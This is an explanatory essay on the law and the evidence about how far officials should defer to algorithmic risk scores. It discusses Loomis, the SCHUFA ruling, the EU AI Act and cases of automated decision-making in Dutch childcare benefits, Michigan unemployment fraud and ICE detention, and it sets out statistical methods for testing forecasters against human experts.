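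## What does the law require, and what has happened when agencies deferred too far?

Few laws specify how much weight an official should give a forecast. Most rules on automated decisions instead require a person to take part, but they vary in how much that person must do.

### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. He scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The report containing the scores included a warning against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge still mentioned the scores, among other factors, when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

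Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its owner kept the method secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his gender into account. The court upheld the sentence, holding that judges may consider COMPAS if they do not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and if they give independent reasons for the sentence. As ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported, the court also required the scores to carry warnings. These state that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data, that no validation study has been done in Wisconsin, and that research suggests the scores may overrate the risk of minority defendants.

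The distinction is hard to apply because a judge is allowed to use the score to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and the answer often determines whether that person gets probation or prison. The warnings give no error rate for the score and no guidance on how far to discount it. A judge could therefore repeat them, list some other reasons and give the score as much weight as before. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017.

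### When a score counts as the decision

Under European law, protection depends first on how automated a decision is. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

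*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. SCHUFA said that it made no decisions because the banks chose whom to lend to. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

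The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that people subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand that information from SCHUFA, and the bank might not have it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

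The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less certain to apply to an official using a tool inside an agency. But its reasoning depends on how people use a score, not on who formally makes the decision. If officials refuse benefits to nearly everyone with a high fraud score, the agency will struggle to argue that the score was only advice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim. This is considerably more than Loomis received.

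A separate directive, not the GDPR, covers police and criminal courts when they investigate or prosecute crime. It prohibits purely automated decisions that seriously affect people unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated analysis of their personal data. The Act's preamble gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of the characteristics covered. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess a suspect's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link the suspect to it.

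The ban does not cover many tools for predicting reoffending, because they do not rely solely on profiling. The Act classes these as high-risk, along with systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or the risks posed by migrants. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

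Those duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses described here. Until then, a European agency that uses a reoffending score must obey data protection law and the ban, but need not follow the Act's rules on human oversight.

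The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems whose rules people alone have written. A points table that officials drew up by hand could therefore fall outside the Act, even if it had the same effect on people's liberty as a machine-learning model.

### British and American rules

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The change took effect on 5 February 2026, along with most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions, according to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator (*Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)*, 2026).

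An organisation may now make significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely even partly on special category data, which includes health and ethnicity (Chambers, *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which organisations must judge partly by how far the decision relied on profiling. The statute does not specify how often a reviewer must disagree with the machine for the involvement to be meaningful. The ICO consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, 2026).

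The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Tools used for bail, sentencing, parole and immigration detention are presumed to be high-impact. An agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone who did not develop the tool review that assessment, monitor the results, train staff, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate.

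Adding a human reviewer does not free an agency from this memorandum's requirements, because OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the exemptions are broad. The requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies or small pilot projects, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them if they would hinder critical operations. The requirements also do not bind state courts, which hold most American bail hearings.

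Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, while the justice and homeland security departments had not published updates.

The Department of Homeland Security did so in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019. The score forecast, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely people living in the community during their immigration cases were to abscond. In the same inventory, the department moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although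 the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. It also listed a new airport screening tool, in use since June, as high-impact but marked an appeal process "not applicable". A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the tool could get someone detained or stopped from travelling.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of many parents' childcare costs. From 2013 its tax authority used a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that an application was incorrect, and sent the applications with the highest scores to officials for checking. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

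The officials could clear an application, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation for the model's high scores, so they knew a family was under suspicion but not what to look for. The agency often stopped payments while it investigated.

The worst harm came when the agency then demanded back the entire allowance from parents who could not document all their costs. In a hypothetical case, a mother who had received €9,000 but could not prove that she had paid a €300 share of the costs could owe all €9,000. The agency refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment, then changed its view in October 2019.

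In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the agency, advised that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and she had no power to correct the mistake herself.

The agency pushed tens of thousands of parents into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs. Courts placed more than 1,000 children from affected families in care, although it is unclear how many of these placements resulted from the debts. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

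The prediction errors were using nationality and treating a possible mistake on a form as a sign of fraud. Requiring full repayment was a policy error, and it would have ruined parents who had made small mistakes even if the model had been perfect. Many parents also came under suspicion without the model, through investigations of childcare agencies.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that checked benefit claims against employers' records to detect fraud. It assessed past conduct rather than forecasting, but the agency deferred to it almost completely.

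Some of its accusations came from averaging earnings over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in January, then lost her job and claimed benefits in February and March. Her employer reported $6,000 for the quarter. If the system spread that sum evenly over the three months, she appeared to have earned $2,000 in each month she claimed benefits.

MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. Someone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of deliberate fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. For nearly two years, the agency let the system issue many fraud findings without human review. It had also cut about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced the system.

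The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency had therefore wrongly accused people about 44,000 times. Some of them went bankrupt. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that victims could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

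Spreading earnings evenly was a prediction error, and so was inferring intent from a mismatch between two records. A mismatch can be a good reason to call someone, but the agency's policy was to treat it as proof of fraud unless the person objected in time, and to impose a severe penalty. More accurate calculations would have reduced the number of false accusations, but the agency would still have punished people for fraud when they had made honest mistakes and missed its message.

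### The tool that stopped recommending release

ICE began using its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. The tool combines database records with interview answers and rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, release, or leaving the choice to a supervisor (Koulish and Evans, 2021, *Punishing with Impunity*). A supervisor made the final decision in every case.

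The ratings were probably never good forecasts. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, and the government produced none. ICE also changed the scoring so that supervisors would override the tool less often, and some characteristics moved from low to medium danger as a result. ICE was fitting the score to its officials' habits instead of to what people did after release, which reversed the usual purpose of a risk tool.

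In February 2015, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond, and on 5 June 2017 it stopped the tool from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after the 2017 change and found that the share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

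An ICE spokesman said that staff could override the tool, according to the 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Staff almost never overrode it to release someone. Hausman found that before the tool changed, officers had rejected well over half of its recommendations to release people but virtually none of those to detain them. The bail judges in Angelova's study, by contrast, overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors, who after the tool changed became more likely to overrule an officer's decision to release someone.

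*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) gives figures from New York on what happened to people the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight. The declaration was evidence for detainees suing ICE.

| | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rated low risk on both scales | 331 | 113 | 163 |
| Tool recommended release | 234 | 82 | 0 |
| Tool left the choice to a supervisor | 1 | 0 | 144 |
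| Tool recommended detention | 96 | 31 | 19 |
| ICE detained without bond | 116 (35%) | 66 (58%) | 158 (97%) |

In 2018 the tool recommended detention for only 19 of these 163 people, but ICE detained 158. Supervisors had a free choice in most of the cases and nearly always chose detention. They were not deferring to a forecast, since the forecast was favourable. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* finds that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE removed the release option. The stricter policy therefore predates the software change, which made it easier to carry out.

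The tool also contained legal errors. It wrongly classed some people facing charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, so ICE told them they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention. ICE did not show the tool's results to immigration judges, detainees or their lawyers. Evans and Koulish report that, according to government figures, ICE detained 63% of people who had a special vulnerability, such as a serious illness, and were not subject to mandatory detention.

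Current rules might not cover a similar tool, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, and a table of points that officials chose without data is arguably such a system. ICE has since gone beyond changing a score and now claims the power to detain many immigrants without considering bond. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, reported in September that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against this policy and that the Supreme Court might soon decide the matter.

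### Does a human reviewer make a tool safe?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies, most of which rely on people to spot a tool's mistakes. The experiments Green reviews suggest that people are poor at this and often make accurate predictions worse. An oversight rule can therefore do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that someone will check it, and by letting managers blame that person when something goes wrong.

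Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify using an algorithm at all for the decision in question and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the tool as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Human reviewers do catch some errors. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. In Michigan, the error rate was about half as high when a person took part, although those may have been easier cases. But 44% of the findings in those cases were still wrong, so Michigan's figures support Green at least as much as they support defenders of human oversight.

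A better reply is that hearing from the person affected, unlike checking a score, brings in facts that neither the tool nor the reviewer has. An official is unlikely to notice on a screen that a computer has spread someone's January wages over three months, but the woman who earned them can explain it in a minute. Dutch parents could likewise have shown which costs they had paid, if officials had given any weight to a partial answer. Green's evidence is about people's ability to correct predictions, so it has little bearing on the value of a hearing.

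However, the hearing has to come before the penalty, and the person in charge has to be free to change the result. A lawsuit over ICE's New York office shows that a formal right to consideration can achieve little without that freedom. In 2020 a court ordered the office to consider release or bond in each case the law covered. Later that year, the detainees' lawyers said in a filing published by the NYCLU (2020) that ICE was still using the altered tool. The case settled in 2022, and The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says the settlement required officers to complete training, document their assessment of each person and tell people their rights.

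According to Newsday, the court found that the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4% between March 2022 and February 2025, which was even less than before the settlement. The judge concluded that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" and ordered it to draw up a plan to comply. The settlement had also required ICE to send the detainees' lawyers regular data on its decisions. Without that data, the completed forms would have looked like evidence that officers were considering each case.

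## How can an institution test whether to defer, and how far?

An agency that requires officials to review every forecast may still not know whether the forecaster predicts better than they do. Published results rarely settle this, because they come from other places, other kinds of case and often older versions of the system. The agency needs to run its own test, and it can do much of the testing before the forecasts affect anyone.

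### Define the cases, then run the forecaster silently

The agency should first write down which cases the test covers, what outcome it concerns and by what date. A court could ask whether each person at a first bail hearing on a felony charge will miss a court date within six months if released, whereas "risky defendants" is too vague to score. A good result on that question would not justify using the same forecaster at sentencing. The agency should also set its threshold for action before the test, because people who choose one after seeing the results can pick the figure that favours the system they want.

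The forecaster then produces a probability for every case, but the officials deciding the case don't see it. They record their own probabilities as well as their decisions, because a decision to detain depends on both a forecast and a view about which error is worse. The developer must not change the system during the test. Old cases are a poor substitute for new ones if the forecaster is a language model, because it may have learned their outcomes in training or may find them in a search.

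### How many cases are enough?

Because both sides forecast the same cases, the agency can compare them case by case. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance of a missed court date and the forecaster gives 20%. If the person appears, the squared errors are 0.09 for the official and 0.04 for the forecaster, a difference of 0.05 in the forecaster's favour. If the person misses court, they are 0.49 and 0.64, a difference of 0.15 in the official's favour. The average of these differences over all cases is the gap between the two Brier scores.

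The number of cases needed is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the smallest gap the agency wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d (its power). If d is 0.01 and s is 0.1, the agency needs (2.8 × 10)², or about 780 cases. To detect a gap half as large, it would need four times as many, about 3,100.

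A gap of 0.01 can matter. In the earlier example of 100 defendants, that was the gap between a forecast that gave everyone the 20% base rate and one that separated them into groups with risks of 10% and 30%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If each official handles 20 cases, and the differences within an official's caseload have a correlation of 0.05, the agency must multiply the total by 1 + 19 × 0.05, which raises it to about 1,530. The problem is worse for a foreign ministry, because 50 questions about one war may provide little more evidence than a single question.

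### Check calibration by risk band and by group

A forecaster can have a better Brier score and still be inaccurate near the threshold, where its forecasts affect decisions. The agency should therefore sort cases into bands by forecast, such as 10 to 20%, and compare the average forecast in each band with how often the outcome happened. It should repeat this check for each group it is concerned about, such as men and women. If women with forecasts of 20% miss court only 12% of the time, a judge who uses a 15% threshold will detain them even though their risk is, on average, below that threshold.

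This check can require more data than comparing Brier scores. With 200 cases in a band where the true rate is 20%, the observed rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Five bands for each of two groups would take 2,000 cases at that precision. An agency with fewer cases can use wider bands, but it should keep a narrow one around its threshold. If it corrects the forecasts after this check, it needs new cases to test the correction.

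### Do the experts know something the forecaster misses?

The less accurate side may still have useful information, which the agency can look for among cases that the forecaster scores alike. Suppose 200 people have forecasts close to 20%, and officials privately rated half of them as riskier than the rest. If 28% of the riskier half miss court, compared with 12% of the others, the officials know something that the forecast leaves out. If 20% of each half miss court, the officials' distinctions were probably noise.

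*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter version of this test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard scoring system estimates a patient's need for hospital care from nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

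The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been the right decision for 60% of patients and would have caught 98% of those who needed care or later had a serious problem. The doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients and caught 99% of those who needed care or later had a serious problem.

The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors had no useful extra information, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. Most swaps made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. But among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and only 2 would have improved them, so no formula that uses only those nine facts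 could capture everything the doctors knew.

Exact matches between cases become rare as the number of facts about each case grows. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups cases that "look the same" to a whole class of models. Within each group, the covariance between the outcome and any of those models' predictions is close to zero, so none of the models can usefully separate the cases. For a class of simple decision trees, the method sorted more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics into seven groups. A hospital could then consult doctors only in the groups where their judgment still predicts the outcome.

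The test doesn't work if the expert's decision changes the outcome. A judge who jails people at random prevents them from missing court, so the decisions would seem to predict who would miss court even though they were random. The hospital data largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back, and because specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on treatment.

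### Would the extra information change the decision?

Even real expertise is worth collecting only if it sometimes changes what the agency does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting an expert equals the average loss from keeping the machine's choice after hearing the expert.

Suppose a harm is five times as bad as a detention, and every detention counts as a loss, whether or not the defendant would have caused harm. Detention is then the better choice when the risk is above 20%. The forecaster puts a defendant's risk at 15%, so the defendant would be released. An interview would raise that estimate to 30% one time in four and lower it to 10% otherwise. At 30%, release has an expected loss equal to 1.5 detentions, so detaining the defendant instead saves 0.5. The interview is therefore worth 0.125 detentions on average.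 If the forecast were 5% and no interview could raise it above 12%, an interview would have no value for this decision, however much it improved the forecast, because the defendant would be released either way.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When false alarms and missed conditions counted as equally bad, radiologists who improved the predictions more also tended to improve the decisions more. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed condition, the radiologist's readings had no estimated value for any decision in 18 of the 25 combinations. An agency that sends officials the cases where they disagree most with the machine may therefore waste much of their time. This calculation doesn't include any value a hearing has as a matter of right.

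### Learning which cases to send to a person

Some systems learn which cases to decide themselves and which to send to a person. Researchers call this "learning to defer", although in these systems the machine defers to the human.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out in *Predict Responsibly* that the obvious method, sending people the cases in which the model is least certain, ignores how good the people are. A model may be bad at recognising skin cancers that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should keep those cases.

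Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that minimises mistakes when all mistakes are equally bad. The system should hand over a case when

P(expert is right | recorded facts) ≥ the model's probability for its most likely answer

If the model's confidence in its forecast is 70%, the system should use that forecast when the expert is right in 65% of similar cases, but use the expert's when the expert is right in 80% of them. When some errors are worse than others, the system compares expected losses instead and can include the cost of the expert's time.

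Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the hand-over rule together. They treat handing a case to the expert as one more answer the model can give, and it counts as correct whenever the expert was right. Training can then focus on cases the expert handles badly. Training requires a sample of expert decisions with known outcomes, which a silent run can provide.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated experts, and real ones are less consistent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that treats a radiologist as equally reliable all day will send some cases to the radiologist at the wrong time. Mou's team did better by updating the rule with each expert's recent results, but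 they also used simulated experts.

The system also gets data on people's accuracy only from the cases it sends them, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the harder problem in which even those results arrive late. An agency can learn more about people's accuracy by sending them a small random share of all cases. It can also compare cases just above and below the cut-off. If the system hands over everything below 70% confidence, cases at 69% and 71% should be almost alike, so a jump in accuracy between them measures the effect of using a person near the cut-off. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the machine's predictions for the handed-over cases are unavailable.

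### Randomise who sees the advice

A forecaster that does well in tests where people don't see its forecasts may still fail to help them once they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without it. In a Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

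The agency should therefore have a computer choose at random which cases come with advice, as Dane County did. Defendants shouldn't know which group they are in, since that could affect their behaviour directly. Assigning whole courtrooms to one group or the other would keep judges from applying the tool's logic to cases without advice, but it requires many courtrooms. To find out how far to defer, the agency can add groups in which the forecast stands unless officials give reasons to override it, or in which a formula averages the forecast with the official's estimate.

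Such a trial needs far more cases than the silent comparison, because each case gets only one decision. A court would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 20% to 18%. A small agency would have to pool its cases with other agencies or accept that it can detect only large effects.

### When to show advice and when to follow it

The average result can hide types of case in which the advice helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive one rule for when to show a recommendation and another for when to follow it. Let ℓ be the harm of a needless bail order relative to the harm of a release that ends in misconduct. Showing the recommendation helps in a given type of case if

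change in bad releases + ℓ × change in needless bail orders < 0

Random assignment lets the court work out the rise in needless bail orders from the fall in good releases. Suppose that advice cuts bad releases from 12 to 8 per 100 hearings and good releases from 58 to 56. The advice prevents four bad releases but adds two needless bail orders, so the court should show it if a needless order is less than twice as bad as a bad release.

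The rule for following a recommendation is more cautious. A judge should follow the tool only in types of case where it would do better than the judge even under the assumption least favorable to the tool about how people who had to post bail would have behaved if they had not had to.

In a simplified example, the judge and the tool disagreed about 20 people. The judge released 12 for whom the tool recommended bail, and 9 of them got into trouble. The judge required bail for the other 8, whom the tool would have released. If all 8 would have got into trouble once released, the tool was right about 9 people and wrong about 11 (those 8 and the 3 released people who stayed out of trouble), so the judge should keep deciding. If the judge had required bail for only 4 people whom the tool would have released, the tool would have been right about at least 9 and wrong about at most 7, so the judge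 should follow it.

In Dane County, the rule supported following the PSA only in the same kind of high-risk case where showing it to judges helped, and following it there cut the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The rule also favours the current decision-maker. If the court already followed the PSA and required equally strong proof before returning decisions to judges, the same data might not justify the switch. Choosing which side bears the burden of proof is partly a value judgment.

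### Keep the evidence current

A successful trial is evidence about one version of a forecaster, used by one group of officials on one population, so the agency needs a way to notice when any of these changes.

The cheapest test is an override log, which should record the forecast, the version of the system, the official's own estimate before seeing the forecast, the reason for the override and the eventual outcome. The agency can then score each reason by comparing outcomes with forecasts. Suppose judges cite "strong family support" to release 100 people whose average forecast risk of missing court is 30%. If only 15 miss court, the reason contains information the forecast lacks, and the developer should consider adding it to the model. If 31 do, the court should stop accepting that reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that American intelligence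 agencies conduct a similar review of how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened afterwards.

The agency should retest whenever the developer changes the system, or when the law, the available services or the mix of cases changes. It also needs routine checks, because staff may not notice a gradual decline. Sánchez argues that doctors can recognise an absurd result for one patient, but routine use did not reveal that a hospital sepsis model performed poorly across patients as a group.

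How often an institution checks should depend on how quickly it could detect an error. If people with forecasts of 20% now have a true risk of 30%, an agency needs outcomes for about 140 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A court that sees 20 such people a month would need seven months, plus the time it takes to learn the outcomes.

Someone other than the developer or the office that bought the tool should choose the test cases, hold the data and publish the results. Permission to use the tool should also expire on a set date, after which officials go back to deciding without it unless its supporters produce new evidence. Without an expiry date, critics have to prove that the tool has failed before anyone removes it. The agency can also defer less without stopping entirely, for example by going back to treating the tool's forecast as advice rather than as the default while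 it investigates a poor result.

### The cost of lost skill

An institution can return to human judgment only if its people can still do the work. A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), raised the concern that doctors lose skill after relying on AI. Sánchez reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

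The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, and suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before using AI and 30.0% after losing it. In the adjusted analyses, detection did not change significantly for either experienced or inexperienced doctors.

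The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error on the overall comparison is wide enough to include a fall to about 26% or a rise to about 32%. Each doctor had also performed only 69 to 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few to lose the habit of searching carefully. Neither study can show how ten years of relying on AI would affect a judge or an intelligence analyst.

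An agency can measure the loss by withholding advice from a random tenth of its cases. If advice prevents two mistakes in every 100 cases, this leads to one extra mistake per 500 cases. But it keeps officials in practice and gives the agency an up-to-date comparison group. Without that group, the agency would eventually have no unaided experts to compare the forecaster with. If even that many extra mistakes would be unacceptable, officials can instead record their own estimates before they see the forecast.

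### When outcomes are rare, slow or hidden

Almost every step fails when the outcome is very rare. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk with 80% power takes about 980 cases. A foreign ministry that follows 50 countries would need about 20 years to learn whether its forecaster's estimates of the annual risk of a coup were right to within a factor of two. It can test the forecaster on more common events, such as mass protests or cabinet resignations, but good results on those are only indirect evidence that it can forecast coups.

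Slow outcomes cause a different problem, because a silent run on ten-year forecasts takes ten years, and by then the developer will have replaced the system many times. The override log can't be scored until the outcomes are known, and retests come too late to protect anyone. Scoring shorter-term forecasts along the way only partly solves this.

Some decisions hide the outcome, as when a court detains someone and never learns how they would have behaved if released. The silent run, the calibration check and the test for expert information then cover only the people who were released, and the override log can't show which detentions were needless. Randomising the advice still works, as it did in Dane County. A court can also learn more by detaining fewer people. If it releases everyone below a certain risk, it will see how all of them behave, including those its judges would have jailed.
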